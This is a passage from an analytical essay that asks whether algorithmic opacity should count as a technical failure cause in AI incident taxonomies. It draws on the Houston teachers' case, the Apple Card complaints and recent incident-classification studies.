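A more useful test for them is whether the harm would have occurred if an explanation had been available. The answer depends on who would have had the explanation, when, and what they could have done with it. An engineer who gets it before launch may be able to fix the model, but a customer who gets it a month after a decision can only complain. The test is stricter than GMF's "contributes" wording, so an incident that fails it could still qualify, but the annotator would then need to explain in some other way how the opacity contributed.

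Opacity can play three different roles in an incident:

- It can hide another fault, so that nobody fixes it in time.
- It can stop people from contesting a decision, whether or not they know that something is wrong with it.
- It can be the wrong itself, if people were owed reasons and didn't get them.

Opacity is most plausibly a cause of failure when it hides a fault. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that opaque decision systems can mask errors and bias and help sustain them. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research to argue that a lack of interpretability can prevent operators from intervening while a system is failing.

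Testing can also reveal a hidden fault, even without an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg open with a recruiting tool at Amazon that disadvantaged women, a bias Amazon discovered through testing. They propose that regulators look at error rates and how they differ between groups, which a company can disclose without revealing how its model works. If a simple test like this would have exposed the fault, the failure to test may matter more than the missing explanation.

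When opacity stops people from contesting a decision, an explanation could prevent the harm by giving someone grounds to have the decision reversed before it takes effect. The explanation would do this without changing the system's output.

When the wrong is the lack of an explanation, the test is too easy to pass, because supplying an explanation would always remove the wrong. In such cases opacity is the failure itself, so it belongs in a list of harms rather than a list of failure causes.

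### Houston and Apple Card

The Houston teachers' case is mainly about contesting decisions. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied a rule that a school district must tell teachers why it is dismissing them in enough detail for them to show any error. SAS refused to give its algorithms to the teachers or the district, which admitted that it didn't verify or audit the scores. The district also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would. On a summary judgment motion, a court reads the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, here the teachers, but the district itself admitted several of these facts.

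If a data-entry mistake had lowered a teacher's score, an explanation of the score wouldn't have prevented the mistake, but it might have let the teacher prove it at a hearing and keep the job. Even that is uncertain, because the court found that the district would not promptly correct a score after someone had found a mistake in it. The union's president identified 12 members whose contracts the district had ended over low scores, and all 12 resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without going through termination proceedings. Some may have left because they had no way to challenge the score, but the opinion doesn't establish this.

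Opacity can also make the test impossible to apply. Courthouse News reported that the teachers had no way of knowing whether an error in the program had lowered their scores. Without that information, nobody can work out how many of them an explanation would have helped. The court also treated whether the scores were calculated accurately and whether they measured good teaching as separate questions. Full access to the code would have settled only the first, which is much like Sullivan's point about link uncertainty.

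The lack of reasons may also have been a wrong in itself. The court cited Supreme Court rulings that fair procedure is meant both to prevent mistakes and to make people feel that the government has treated them fairly. Even a teacher with a correct score could have a complaint based on the second purpose.

In the Apple Card case, opacity apparently hid no fault. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that the decisions it asked the bank to explain were consistent with the bank's credit policy and had no unlawful basis. On that evidence, a better explanation would not have changed the original credit limits.

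Contesting the limits changed the outcome in the two best-known complaints, from Heinemeier Hansson and a co-founder of Apple. The bank reviewed both couples' files again and within days raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. But the bank's six-month wait for appeals had been at least as much of an obstacle as the missing reasons, and the bank reopened the files because of publicity. An explanation would most likely have prevented the customers' confusion, and the department thought that internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a set date had added to the problem. An annotator could reasonably say that opacity contributed to the complaints, but it is harder to say that it contributed to a failure of the system, because the system seems to have set limits as the bank intended.

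### A cause or an obstacle to repair?

One reply to the main objection is that GMF allows an incident to have several failure causes, so Lack of Explainability doesn't have to produce the wrong output by itself. Pittaras and McGregor give an example of this kind for Lack of Transparency, in which it prevents people from diagnosing or fixing bias. The same reasoning would apply to Lack of Explainability when engineers can inspect a model fully and still not understand it.

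In this example the bias causes the damage, and opacity matters only once somebody tries to repair the system. But by hindering repair, opacity can also be a cause of what happens later. An investigator would list a broken smoke alarm among the reasons people failed to escape a fire, even though the alarm didn't start it.

Timing makes the difference. Suppose a company uses a hiring tool from January to October, and it wrongly rejects applicants who have had career breaks. Managers notice the pattern in March, but the engineers can't find out why it happens, and the company keeps using the tool while they look. With a usable explanation they would have fixed it by April. Opacity played no part in the rejections in January and February, but without it the company wouldn't have rejected the same kinds of applicant from April on. (The managers could also have switched the tool off, so their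 decision to keep it is another cause.)

In the case of the mistranslated post about the bulldozer, by contrast, Facebook's software made one bad translation, and the police arrested and released the man before anyone could have fixed the software. Even if Facebook's engineers could not explain the error, that would not have caused it, though it would have made similar errors harder to prevent.

Pittaras and McGregor's example supports treating opacity as a cause, but mainly in failures that continued or recurred after someone had reason to investigate. For a single sudden failure, the annotator would need evidence that someone, such as an operator deciding whether to override the system, was relying on an explanation at the time.

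### A technical fault or a choice?

Another objection is that GMF covers technical causes, while opacity is often a company's choice. Cofone and Strandburg make the general argument without discussing GMF. Companies and public bodies often justify secrecy by saying they must protect trade secrets or stop people from gaming the system. These claims can be genuine, but they can also protect an organisation from scrutiny of its bad decisions. Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate the importance of technical opacity, since an organisation can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable algorithm, such as the characteristics of its training data.

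Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of opacity in machine learning helps to separate the technical cases from the others. As *Data over dialogue* (2025) and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarise it, opacity has at least three sources:

- Secrecy: a company or state conceals how the system works.
- Technical illiteracy: the people looking at the system lack the knowledge to understand it.
- Complexity: the model's calculations don't correspond to any reasoning that a human could follow.

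A technical label best fits opacity that comes from complexity, because neither disclosure nor training would remove it. A company can end secrecy without changing the system. Technical illiteracy depends on the audience as much as on the system, since an engineer may easily follow a formula that a benefits claimant cannot understand. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, and "standard" opacity, which comes from the way a system processes data. Lack of Explainability would fit the standard kind.

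Real cases often involve both secrecy and complexity. In Houston, SAS kept its methods secret, and the scores also resulted from "many layers of calculations". Either could explain why the expert failed to reproduce the scores, since the expert had more access than a teacher but not necessarily complete access.

Complexity is partly a choice too, because a lender can often use a simpler model, but this doesn't seem a good reason to reject the label. Developers also choose their training data, and few people would object to calling Limited Training Data a technical cause. "Technical" describes where the fault lies and leaves open who is responsible for it. The objection is stronger against Lack of Transparency, which GMF also lists as a technical failure even though it may result solely from a decision by a company's lawyers. Pittaras and McGregor accept that incidents usually have causes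 of several kinds and that safe design also requires organisational processes.

### Diagnosis from press reports

Even if opacity can be a technical cause, an annotator may not be able to recognise it from newspaper articles. Turri and Dzombak argue in *Why We Need to Know More* that incident taxonomies rely too heavily on "phenotypical" categories, which describe characteristics people can observe, and that this makes it difficult to identify the "genotypical" ones, which describe underlying factors. Finding those factors may require information about a system's inputs and outputs, its training and testing data, or its weights, which press reports seldom include.

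Their comparison covers the AIID with CSET's taxonomy and two other databases, but not GMF. GMF partly attempts what they ask for, because its failure causes are meant to be underlying factors. But its annotators work mostly from the same reports, so the criticism of the evidence still applies.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation at a NIST workshop, Turri (2026) again says that causes are hard to determine from what people can observe, partly because of unsolved problems in explainability. Here opacity is an obstacle for the investigator, which is not enough to justify the label. Turri's suggestions include a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand reports that officials can investigate, and a channel for engineers to report failures anonymously.

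Richards and colleagues come closer to addressing GMF. They accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim of helping developers learn from one another's technical failures, because media reports lack the necessary detail. They describe the plan for expert labels as a way to provide "speculative intuition" and say that it has had limited impact. Companies have not supplied the missing detail either. Only 48 of the 962 incidents they studied had a report tagged as a response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer or deployer.

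They also cite an exception, a 2022 study by Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. This was possible because regulators had published detailed investigations. In the Houston and Apple Card cases, the best evidence about who could explain what also comes from official sources, a court opinion and a regulator's report, rather than from the press.

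The defence of GMF is that its confidence levels, snippets and comments show the uncertainty. Pittaras and McGregor also expected early versions of the data to be noisy and to improve through rounds of correction. This is a good answer to the charge of false certainty, at least where readers can see the supporting material. But it doesn't strengthen the evidence behind a "potential" label based on two newspaper articles, and the snippets don't help someone who sees only a total.

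Press reports are also better evidence for some roles of opacity than for others. Reporters talk to people who lost a job or got a low credit limit, so they can often establish that someone asked for reasons and got none. They are less likely to learn that a company's engineers tried and failed to trace a fault. The evidence is therefore probably weakest for cases where opacity hides another fault, and that role best fits a list of technical causes.

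### How newer classifications treat opacity

Three classifications from 2025 and 2026 have no technical cause equivalent to Lack of Explainability. They show where other researchers put opacity when sorting incidents, though none was written as a criticism of GMF.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar public collection, in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Of their 14 failure modes, the closest to lack of explainability is a lack of transparency about a model's capabilities or limitations, which they found in three incidents. They treat it as a problem with how developers release a system. It concerns whether users know how accurate or robust the system is, not whether anyone can explain a particular output.

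The low number is unsurprising. Malicious use was a failure mode in 198 of the incidents, many of which involved deepfakes, and explaining the model would have done little to help the victims. Li and colleagues also looked for the issues that "most proximally contributed to the harm", a rule that tends to exclude background conditions like opacity.

Li and colleagues make weaker causal claims than GMF does. In an earlier preprint they wrote that use-related issues "caused" most of the incidents, but in the published version they say only that most were "associated with" such failures, and they call the analysis "strictly correlative". GMF's annotators have similar evidence, but applying a known label commits them to saying that a factor almost certainly contributed.

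*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, treats opacity mainly as an organisational matter. The technical causes it lists are performance errors and bias, which account for 25 incidents. The most prominent organisational cause is "Lack of informed consent/transparency", which mostly means that companies didn't tell people how they collected or used their data. In four incidents, developers refused to correct false outputs and withheld details of their systems from government agencies. The study discusses this under legal non-compliance, which supports the objection that opacity is often a choice. For 15 incidents, it records that the reports gave no information about the cause, which is clearer than leaving the field empty.

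The categories in Popchanovska and colleagues' taxonomy are responses to failures, although they describe it as a taxonomy of systemic AI failures. They used a language model to extract these responses from 9,705 news articles and sort them. Transparency is one type of remedy in the taxonomy, and it includes documenting systems, disclosing risks and giving users rights. A remedy's usefulness doesn't prove that its absence caused the original problem. The explanation that Apple added to its website may well prevent some complaints, but customers' credit limits didn't result from the lack of one.
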